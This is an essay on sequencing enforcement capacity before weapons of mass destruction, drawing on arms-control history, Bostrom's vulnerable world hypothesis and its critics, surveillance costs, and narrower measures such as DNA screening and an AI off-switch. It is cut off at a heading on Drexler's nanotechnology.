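# Whether to build enforcement capacity before weapons of mass destruction become available

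## The question and the concepts it needs

Enforcement capacity is the ability to detect a forbidden activity and to stop or punish it. A weapon of mass destruction is a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or a future technology that could kill on a comparable or larger scale. People have disagreed since the first atomic bombs about whether enforcement capacity should come before the weapons. Diplomats argued about this in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Scientists did so again in the 1950s, when the prospects of a nuclear test ban depended on whether anyone could detect a test. The same question now arises in policy on made-to-order DNA and advanced artificial intelligence.

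Suppose experts expect that in ten years a small group with modest means will be able to make a certain weapon. Suppose also that an inspection system good enough to catch such a group would take fifteen years to agree on and build. For the system to be ready in time, work on it should have begun five years ago. If work begins today, the weapon will be available for five years before the system is ready.

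But the experts' ten-year estimate is a guess. The weapon might take thirty years or prove impossible, while one that nobody had listed might arrive in four. A government that starts now may spend fifteen years building the wrong enforcement capacity, but if it waits for better evidence, that evidence may be an attack. This is a choice about sequencing, which means influencing the order in which technologies and institutions arrive rather than deciding whether they arrive at all.

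### Monitoring, prohibition and enforcement

Discussions of "controlling" a weapon often conflate three things that can exist separately. Monitoring means finding out whether a forbidden activity is taking place; arms controllers call it verification when it checks compliance with an agreement. Prohibition is the legal rule. Enforcement capacity is the power to stop or punish whoever breaks the rule.

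Suppose forty states sign a treaty banning an engineered blight that kills wheat, but they do not know whether anyone is complying. One of them then develops an air sampler and detects blight spores downwind of a laboratory in another member state. Even so, the laboratory keeps working, because the suspect state exports half the region's fertilizer and its neighbours do not want to quarrel with it. Without the treaty, the sampler would have detected the same spores, but the suspect government could have truthfully replied that it had broken no rule. A neighbour with an air force but no sampler would not have known which building to threaten.

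Real proposals have had the same gaps. In September 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the UN a draft agreement under which states would promise not to develop new types of weapons of mass destruction, meaning types that did not yet exist. The text, in the United Nations' *Prohibition of the Development and Manufacture of New Types of Weapons* (1975), provided little enforcement. Each state would prevent violations on its own territory. A state that suspected another would consult it and, if that failed, could complain to the UN Security Council with supporting evidence. The draft provided for no inspectors to collect such evidence. Any investigation would depend on the Council, where the Soviet Union and the four other permanent members each held a veto. In place of a list of banned weapons, the draft had a bracketed note that the list would be settled in negotiations.

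Monitoring technology can also develop faster than the law, leaving states able to observe much that they have no agreed right to observe. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged in 1985 that intelligence-gathering technology had advanced far beyond the international rules and institutions meant to regulate it, and that political friction had followed.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the classic treatment of the gap between catching a violator and doing something about it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined the idea that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He brought the point to a wider public in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Roberts (2001) revisited in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.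 As Roberts recounts, Iklé separated two military responses to cheating. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it was before the agreement. Iklé expected these alone to deter little, because the cheater's wager would then be "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures go further and leave the cheater worse off, through renewed military spending and an end to negotiated restraint.

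The reasoning goes easily into a formula. Let *G* be what a state gains from successful cheating and *C* the penalty it suffers, beyond losing the gain, if others respond. Let *p* be the chance that they detect the violation and *q* the chance that, having detected it, they act. Cheating is then a bad bet only if

*pq* × *C* > (1 − *pq*) × *G*.

With restoration alone, *C* is zero, and a violator gains on average from cheating unless detection and response are both certain. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten (*p* = 0.9) and governments act on one case in five (*q* = 0.2), the penalty has to exceed about four and a half times the gain to deter cheating. Perfect inspectors would lower that only to four times the gain. If governments instead acted nine times in ten, with the same inspectors, a penalty of about a quarter of the gain would be enough. These figures are invented, but they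 show that better detection adds little deterrence when nobody expects a response.

How likely states are to respond to a violation depends on politics, and the record is mixed. By 2001, Roberts writes, the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own commissions or inspectorates, and the Security Council had become a court of last resort for the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Iklé had foreseen little of this. But the spread of treaties with many members had created a new problem, because a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq.

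The need for governments willing to punish violations complicates any plan to build enforcement capacity in advance. Sensors and laboratories can stand ready for a decade, and so can trained inspectors if someone pays them, but it is much less clear that governments' willingness to punish can last that long. Iklé thought world opinion was impotent partly because "memory is so short".

### Weapons for states and weapons for individuals

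Iklé was writing about governments. The size of a penalty matters to a government because it has a known location and much to lose. The small group in the opening example may have no known location and little to lose.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes these two dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few individuals with unusual motives are very likely to devastate civilization. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, typically states, can cause that devastation and have incentives to do it. An example would be a nuclear standoff in which whichever side struck first would survive. Fear of the other side's first strike could be reason enough to attack, even if no one involved were mad or cruel.

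A planner needs to know both how hard a weapon is to make and how destructive it is, because a more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if fewer people are able to make it. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. That would be a grave terrorist threat, but most cities would probably survive it, and he doubts that it would endanger civilization. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to endanger civilization.

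The two dangers require different enforcers. Punishment after the fact is a weak tool against individuals. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. One in a million is about eight thousand people worldwide. Even certain arrest would not deter them, so somebody has to intercept them beforehand, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. That work falls to domestic authorities because they have jurisdiction over the laboratory, the supplier and the suspect.

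Domestic police are close to useless against states, because even perfect control over citizens does not restrain the government that exercises it. Bostrom notes that strong social control may have made past wars bloodier by making conscription and war taxes easier to impose. Restraining states would require an authority above them, or at least an arrangement among them, that can inspect, judge and respond. Both domestic and international enforcement may be necessary for weapons that individuals could make. If a single release can kill billions, one country that declines to police its laboratories endangers all the others, even if its reason is respect for privacy. The Soviet draft of 1975 required each government to prevent violations at home but provided no way to check that it did.

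A technology can also move from one category to the other. A new method may at first require rare equipment and expertise, and then within some years become usable by an average person. An inspectorate designed for a dozen governments could be fully working by the time the danger moves to ten thousand private workshops, which it was not designed to inspect. Anyone who starts building enforcement capacity fifteen years ahead has to guess which of the two enforcers will be needed, as well as when the weapon will arrive.

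### Warning time and build time

Whether a government can safely wait to build an enforcement system depends on warning time and build time. Warning time is the time between when a danger becomes clear to those who must act and when protection has to work. Build time is how long it takes to agree on, construct and test the system. Waiting is safe only if build time is shorter than warning time. If build time is longer, the difference is the period of exposure.

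Warning time depends on when the people who must act learn of the danger, which can be years after the first expert sees it. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, almost twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. President Roosevelt heard of the possibility through a letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein prepared in 1939, about six years before the bombing. The danger became clear to most governments and nearly all citizens in August 1945, when the weapon was already in use. An international system needed the agreement of those governments, so the warning time for creating one was roughly zero. Bostrom holds that warning time "could even be negative", for instance when those who know of a danger cannot safely explain it.

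Build time includes both technical and political work, and the political work can take longer. In October 1975, for example, the Soviet foreign ministry official Viktor Israelyan visited the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to explain the ban his government had proposed that year. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 256194 From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1975), he conceded that if the Americans had dozens of questions about the ban, his own side had hundreds, and that discussions might take "one, two, five or even ten years". His estimate covered only the talks. Nobody had yet proposed a monitoring system that could be built once they ended.

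Nuclear inspectors already use a small-scale version of the same comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use into bombs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the rule that the time the agency allows itself to detect a diversion should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The rule assumes that the state already has the secret facilities, has tested the process, and has assembled the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Even under these worst-case assumptions, if detection takes as long as conversion, no time remains to respond before the components are finished. For the same reason, the time needed to build a whole enforcement system has to include getting the responders ready as well as the detectors.

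The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It assumes that governments start on the day the warning comes, which they seldom do. It also treats build time and warning time as known, when planners can only estimate them. If build time is probably fifteen years and warning time could be anything from two to twenty, waiting is likely to work only if warning time falls near the upper end of that range. But build time can shrink. Frightened governments may agree in months to what they would otherwise debate for a decade, and work done ahead of time shortens what is left. Of the fifteen years in the opening example, perhaps eight go on designing instruments, testing them and drafting procedures. If governments do that work early, the remaining build time is seven years, and ten years of warning would be enough.

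### Four policies

One policy is to build the enforcement system first and hold back both the ban and the technology until it works. Any later ban can then be enforced from its first day. The drawback is that no rule exists in the meantime, and a state that already has the weapon can keep postponing the ban by claiming that the system is not quite ready.

Another option is to ban the weapons first and build enforcement capacity later. States can make a promise quickly and at little expense, and it may establish a norm against such weapons. It also reduces the pressure to pay for inspectors. The Soviet draft took this approach, but its weakness was that its list of banned weapons was empty. Israelyan told the Americans that Soviet officials had tried and failed to name the weapons to be banned, because the scientists they asked were certain that new types would come but could not predict which.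 Forty-two years later, in 2017, the UN General Assembly was still asking the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, to keep the matter under review. The Conference was to recommend talks "when necessary" on "identified types of such weapons", which in practice means waiting for the warning before starting talks.

Governments can also develop the ban and the enforcement system together in stages, forbidding roughly what monitors can detect and widening the ban as the instruments improve. This spreads the cost and lets each side learn whether the other keeps its word, but it works badly if the weapon becomes available all at once.

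Finally, states can forgo the technology. Bostrom regards a general halt to invention as hopeless and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports giving up particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. States that forgo a technology still need enforcement, since somebody has to notice if a rival carries on. A milder option is to delay the dangerous technology and speed up the protective one, which gives states more time to build enforcement capacity. *Differential technology development* (2022) argues for this approach and finds that it can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. However, it depends on foreseeing which technologies will be dangerous and which protective, and harms are hardest to foresee early on, when control is easiest (the Collingridge dilemma).

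Acting early can also do harm. A government can use a system built to watch for would-be mass murderers against its opponents, long before any mass murderer appears. It can direct money and political effort at the wrong threat, as the Soviet government would have if its officials had filled in their list by guesswork. Limits on research or trade can deny people medicines and energy that the same science would have produced, to guard against a weapon that may never become available.

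## Bostrom's case for surveillance kept on standby

A government that builds enforcement capacity first may have to pay for protection against a weapon that nobody can yet describe. Bostrom gives the best-known argument that this could still be worth doing. He argues that some inventions might arrive with so little warning that only a surveillance system already in place could stop people from using them. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system in advance and keeping most of its powers on standby until an emergency.

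### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom likens invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way of putting them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

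To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that Szilard realized in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and each person he tells may tell others. If Roosevelt bans nuclear physics, universities have to close departments, and the dismissed physicists speculate about the reason until some of them work out the secret. Scientists abroad discover it independently. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, after a few cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions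 fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any longer.

The story is no evidence that such an easy weapon exists, but it does show how much the control of real nuclear weapons depends on the scarcity of one ingredient. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a similar point in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), recalling that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude bomb was alarmingly simple for anyone who already had the plutonium. If a bomb could be made from things like batteries and window panes, inspectors could not track its ingredients as they can track plutonium.

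### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only escape is for civilization to move far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

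- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

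Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population alive at the time, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The economic threshold is also far outside experience, since the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he thinks a disaster well short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government.

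The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because civilization might leave the default condition in time. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Surveillance of individuals mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities, where the danger comes from a few people, rather than Type-2a vulnerabilities, where it comes from states. Bostrom suggests that the Cold War could have become a Type-2a case if missile submarines had been easy to track, warheads more fragile and launches very hard to detect, because neither superpower could then have counted on being able to retaliate. For states, he proposes a global institution that can order disarmament and inspect as intrusively as necessary. He adds that it might keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm.

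### The timing argument

Someone might accept all of this and still argue that governments can wait to build the surveillance system until a particular danger appears. Bostrom's answer can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A surveillance and response system reliable enough to stop determined individuals takes many years to build, without counting the time needed to win political support.
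2. International agreement on a grave common danger can take decades.
3. The interval between a vulnerability becoming clearly visible and protection having to work might be days or hours, or even negative.
4. Therefore, in some scenarios, protection will work only if it exists before the vulnerability comes into view.

The system would probably take years to build at present, though it may take less time in future. Phones and street cameras already supply some of the hardware. Bostrom thinks that society may drift towards near-total transparency because monitoring is convenient, until a small further step would complete the system. A government that started from there would need much less time. Making the system reliable might then be the slow part, because the software has to tell weapon-making from ordinary work, and its developers would have no recordings of anyone making a weapon that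 does not yet exist. They could add a description once the danger was known. Starting early would therefore help most with the cameras, the network and the people who respond to an alarm.

Bostrom cites the limited results of decades of nuclear disarmament talks and the poor record on climate change as evidence that international agreement is slow. He also mentions a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemists first warned of the damage in 1974, and governments signed the protocol in 1987, two years after researchers reported the most dramatic evidence, the ozone hole over Antarctica. Diplomats had done much of the preparation before that report. Substitutes for the chemicals were also within reach, an advantage that a treaty requiring every state to watch its citizens would lack. A dominant state could act faster by imposing a scheme on everyone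 else. Bostrom accepts that this would in theory meet the need, though many states would resist it as fiercely as the danger.

The claim about very short warning matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that a leading biology laboratory published a result last week and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction. This could happen, but he gives no estimate of how likely it is. He also allows that a technology may take years to spread from specialists to everyone else, which would give governments time to screen the few people able to use it and prepare more lasting measures. Nielsen also observes that dangerous weapons are seldom found by chance and usually come from a better understanding that directs the search. Somebody is therefore likely to see the danger coming, as Szilard did, although the people with that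 understanding may be the ones looking for a weapon.

Very short warning is also a problem for standby, because someone has to notice the danger before switching the system on. If a blogger publishes a recipe on Monday and the authorities see it that evening, a standby system might catch people who start work on Tuesday. But if a chemist finds the recipe alone and tells no one, the first sign may be the attack. Stopping the chemist would require a system that was already watching everybody, which would give up most of what standby was supposed to preserve. Standby therefore suits dangers that give hours or days of notice, which is enough time to switch a system on but not to build one from scratch.

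The argument also assumes that no other protection would work. A cheap vaccine, good masks or better air filters might make an engineered disease survivable without surveillance, and then the conclusion would not follow. A defender can reply that a disease ordinary countermeasures can handle was never a Type-1 vulnerability, because it would not devastate civilization by default. That is correct, but it makes the assumption true by definition, and nobody knows how many future weapons will be ones that only surveillance can stop.

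Bostrom's conclusion concerns "some scenarios", and his recommendation is equally limited. He writes that the protection surveillance and global governance would offer is a considerable reason to favour them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against them, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he takes them to be well known. Critics have often read him as recommending a world surveillance state. His summary for policymakers encourages this reading, since he writes there that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In that sentence he describes what full protection would require, without saying whether it would be worth having.

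### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and audio to remote computers, where software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Other software and other people monitor the officers. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation.

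Bostrom chose the Orwellian names intentionally, and he offers the details only as examples. In one variation, the system sends an anonymized feed to a hundred random citizens and passes it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. Encryption would no longer hide anything, because the cameras would see what people typed.

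Bostrom argues that continuous surveillance of the whole world may soon be affordable. If the cost falls to around $140 per person a year, he writes, it would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that was true in 2019 depends on the measure of GDP. Covering about 7.7 billion people would have cost roughly $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (about $87 trillion), slightly more than he claimed, but 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (around $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With about 8.3 billion people in 2026, the same $140 each would come to some $1.16 trillion. That is just under 1 per cent of output at market rates (roughly $120 trillion) and under 0.6 per cent at purchasing-power parity. Part of the growth in output is inflation, however, which would have raised the price of the system too.

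Neither measure is exactly right, because tags and computers sell at world prices, which suit market exchange rates better, while officers earn local wages. A world average also obscures how much countries differ in what they can afford. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 is 14 per cent of output, more than most governments could spend on any one thing. Richer countries would have to pay for the poorer ones, since a pathogen that can kill billions makes every unwatched country a danger to the rest.

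The bigger uncertainty is the $140 itself, which is a condition in the argument and not an estimate of what the system would cost. The actual cost depends heavily on how well the software can judge what it sees, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the software wrongly flags each of eight billion people once a year, an officer needs five minutes to review a flag, and each officer works 1,800 hours a year at a total cost of $20,000. The system then needs about 370,000 officers, who cost less than a dollar per wearer. If the software wrongly flags each person once a day, the system needs about 135 million officers at some $340 per wearer, well over twice the budget. Better software has already been making surveillance cheaper. Reviewing earlier research, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) conclude in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour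 of mass surveillance, but they do not put a price on a system like the Panopticon.

Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. A standby system would forgo most of that saving, because it would have to be built and maintained at close to full cost while ordinary crime went on much as before. A finance minister would have an obvious reason to use it against burglary, and then against whatever else the government considered a crime.

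### Turnkey totalitarianism

A surveillance system that a good government leaves idle is also available to the next government. Bostrom calls this turnkey totalitarianism, since a would-be tyrant need only turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove. They would be a powerful tool for any later officials who turned them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment. Bostrom accepts that building such a system creates this risk even if its builders never mean to use it fully.

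Bostrom's main safeguard is what he calls structured transparency. The system could operate only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information that a particular decision required. Suppose five institutions each hold a key and all five must agree. If a despot has a one in ten chance of subverting any one of them, and the five are independent, the chance of subverting them all is one in a hundred thousand. If a single president appoints the heads of all five, capturing the presidency may be enough, which would raise the chance to about one in ten. The protection therefore depends on the institutions being independent, and cryptography cannot make them so. Requiring all five to agree also slows the response, and they may not reach agreement in time to stop a danger that gives six hours' notice.

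Recent experience with AI surveillance gives reason to doubt such safeguards. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, from conception to current use, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The systems include cameras that read number plates, police vans with live facial recognition, and the platform that Chinese authorities use to integrate surveillance data. The researchers found features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected sharp differences between the two. Authorities used administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment. Rules failed to deter misuse, and the required human checks failed because staff ignored procedure.

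One of their findings bears directly on structured transparency. Centralized systems run by security agencies often escaped formal oversight, but when responsibility was spread across companies, administrators and police, it was hard to hold anyone to account. Five keyholders could prevent abuse, though each might instead assume that the other four were checking. The study covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough information about them was public in English, so it cannot show how often surveillance leads to abuse. None of the six was designed from the start to give independent parties a veto.

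Nielsen draws hope from that gap in experience. He considers Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are other ways out, but he also wants people to think seriously about whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. He calls the aim "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provable" means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He notes that most existing systems developed with little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among parties with different motives and often face no competition, so designers have obvious improvements to try. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen. But Apple cannot imprison him,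 as he acknowledges, and a system meant to stop mass murderers would need that power, which weakens the comparison.

### How much risk of despotism would be worth accepting?

Bostrom thinks protection against devastation might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism, but he does not say how much. A rough calculation, using figures invented for illustration, shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose that each year brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a devastating vulnerability that arrives unannounced, and that a standby system would stop half of such cases. The system then lowers the yearly chance of devastation by 0.05 percentage points. Let *c* be the yearly chance, added by building the system, that a despot captures it and locks in his rule. Let *k* be how bad that lock-in would be compared with devastation. On these considerations alone, the system is worth having only if

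*c* × *k* < 0.1% × 0.5 = 0.05%.

The gain vanishes when *c* reaches 0.05 per cent divided by *k*.

| Lock-in compared with devastation (*k*) | Yearly capture chance at which the gain vanishes | In odds | The same chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 39% |
| Half as bad | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Equally bad | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | 4.9% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |
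| A hundred times as bad | 0.0005% | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% |

Reasonable people could choose very different rows. If the vulnerability would kill everyone, lock-in might be much less bad, because people would survive under a despot and their descendants might one day be free. But an event that only just meets Bostrom's threshold would leave 85 per cent of people alive, and they might rebuild within a few generations. A regime that can see every conspiracy as it forms might last much longer than that, so this case would belong towards the bottom of the table.

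Even to meet the limit in the middle row, an institution would have to be remarkably secure. If each of the world's roughly two hundred states had a one in two thousand chance per year of falling to a despot, it would happen somewhere about once a decade. In 2021 alone, soldiers seized power in Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan. The designers of a surveillance system could presumably guard it better than the average government guards itself, and a coup in one country would not capture a system run by many. But to get within the limit, they would have to do far better than governments have done.

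Bostrom replies that only the added risk of totalitarianism should count, because a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Building the system could then even reduce the risk. Suppose that without the careful project there is a 0.04 per cent yearly chance that a frightened government builds its own Panopticon and a despot takes control of it. Suppose the careful project removes that chance but has a 0.07 per cent chance of being captured itself. The added risk is only 0.03 per cent, which is acceptable if lock-in is no worse than devastation. He is right that only the added risk matters, but it is less clear that the careful project would replace the reckless one. A frightened government that inherited a standby system could remove its safeguards in a week, whereas one that had to start from nothing would need years, during which the fear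 might pass.

The assumption that standby would stop half of the cases is also generous, because somebody must notice the danger in time to switch the system on. If half of the attacks that a fully running system would stop come before anyone switches it on, standby stops only a quarter of all cases, and every limit in the table halves.

### How many people want mass death?

Very few people want to kill at random on an enormous scale, and some terrorists have political aims that a catastrophe would defeat. Those who want destruction for its own sake may be isolated or incompetent. If hardly anyone is both able to make a weapon and willing to use it, the case for watching everyone is much weaker.

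Bostrom replies that the two groups have already come close. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Motives also need not be apocalyptic. Some people would destroy a city for revenge or extortion, or because of a delusion, and after one such attack the idea would occur to many more. His estimate that more than one person in a million is undeterrable is only a judgment of plausibility, though. The exact number would matter if an easy weapon could destroy only one city at a time, since hundreds of such people would have to act before civilization was in danger, but it would hardly matter if one person could kill billions with a single release.

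He uses this uncertainty to argue that shrinking the group would help little. Suppose that the number of willing attackers needed for devastation could be anything from one to a thousand, with each tenfold step equally likely, and that a thousand such people exist. Devastation is then certain. If a programme halves their number, the remaining five hundred still suffice in log(500)/log(1,000), or about 90 per cent, of cases, so the risk falls by only about a tenth. With a range from one to a million, and a million such people, halving the group cuts the risk by about a twentieth. Bostrom himself estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

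The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too soon on the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilization. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, reducing totalitarianism would also shrink this group. Surveillance could enlarge it by leading to creeping totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people. The growing danger would then seem to justify still more surveillance.

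Ćirković's argument needs more evidence than he gives. He cites scholarship on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but his central example comes from a novel, and he doesn't count the would-be mass killers such regimes have produced. In that novel, the astrophysicist's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not tyranny. Bostrom's arithmetic also applies when the group grows. If halving the group would lower the risk by a tenth at most, then doubling it from five hundred to a thousand would raise the risk by only about a ninth. That makes the vicious circle less alarming, unless surveillance multiplied the group many times over. Ćirković can answer that even a small reduction gives people more time, and that an attack may require several willing people who can find and trust one another, in which case shrinking the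 group might reduce its ability to act more than proportionally.

His other proposal is meant to give more warning. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to how a car mechanic can repair a machine with thousands of parts because he knows what each group of parts does. But the mechanic works on a car that already exists, while a map of undiscovered technologies would have its largest gaps where surprises are most likely. A good map would also be useful to attackers, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself create danger by producing harmful information.

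### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the whole discussion for starting from an unproven trend in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responding to an early version of the paper. Many people in technology claim that it is becoming easier for small groups to do great damage with bombs, germs or computers, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who maintained in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could two thousand years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for help with the paper. Sandberg had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. It rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed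 large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against the idea that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, which is what the hypothesis concerns. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer, declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but no experience with ordinary explosives could have prepared him for a chain reaction. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin coating. Its inhabitants would have almost no experience of fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could make some oxygen and a spark and set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry,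 so the example illustrates how ignorance can hide a danger but does not prove that such a planet is possible. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks most people assume something like it without having argued for it.

Hanson also suspects that extreme and unlikely scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. This worry would remain even if dangerous jumps were possible. For every imagined disaster that stronger government would prevent, someone could imagine one that it would cause. Bostrom looks for neglected advantages of stronger governance and sets aside the drawbacks as familiar, but there may be neglected drawbacks too.

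Some of these drawbacks come from the watchers' own incentives. A government able to prevent mass death will not necessarily use its power for that. Governments pay farm subsidies that economists have long considered wasteful, because the farmers who benefit are organized and the taxpayers who lose are not. A world authority would face the same pressures, with fewer rivals to expose its mistakes. It would also have reasons to keep dangerous technologies for itself, as Bostrom's suggestion of a global nuclear arsenal illustrates, and to block harmless inventions that might weaken its power. Bostrom recognizes part of this problem. He writes that if a special interest or a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. His framework leaves room to count the objection against a world government,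 but he does not try to judge how serious it is.

### Narrower systems

Bostrom would start with measures far more modest than the Panopticon. He suggests tracking key biological materials and equipment, running background checks on staff in certain laboratories, protecting whistleblowers better, and vetting the customers of biotechnology suppliers more closely, including those who order synthetic DNA. These measures can be put in place early, and a despot would gain little from a list of people who work with dangerous pathogens.

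Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar proposal for advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They call for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Like Bostrom's standby system, it would be built first, and governments would decide later whether to use it. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want to be able to call one. Much of the monitoring would target specialized chips and the computing they do, which is less intrusive than having everyone wear a camera around their neck. Even so, they rate the risk of a bad lock-in under an Off Switch and halt as medium, compared with low for loss of control, misuse and war.

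Narrow systems lack the generality that made Bostrom's proposal attractive. He warns that they cover only particular scenarios and that their protection may be temporary. Their designers must know roughly what to watch, but the argument for building early was strongest for weapons that nobody had foreseen. For example, excellent records of pathogen laboratories would not help a government prepare for a bomb made of glass and batteries.

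## Protective technology before dangerous nanotechnology

Surveillance and laboratory records are used to find the person who is about to use a weapon. Another way to prepare is to build a defense against the weapon itself and have it working before the weapon spreads. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler drew up a detailed plan of this kind for a technology that still does not exist.

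### The danger Drexler described

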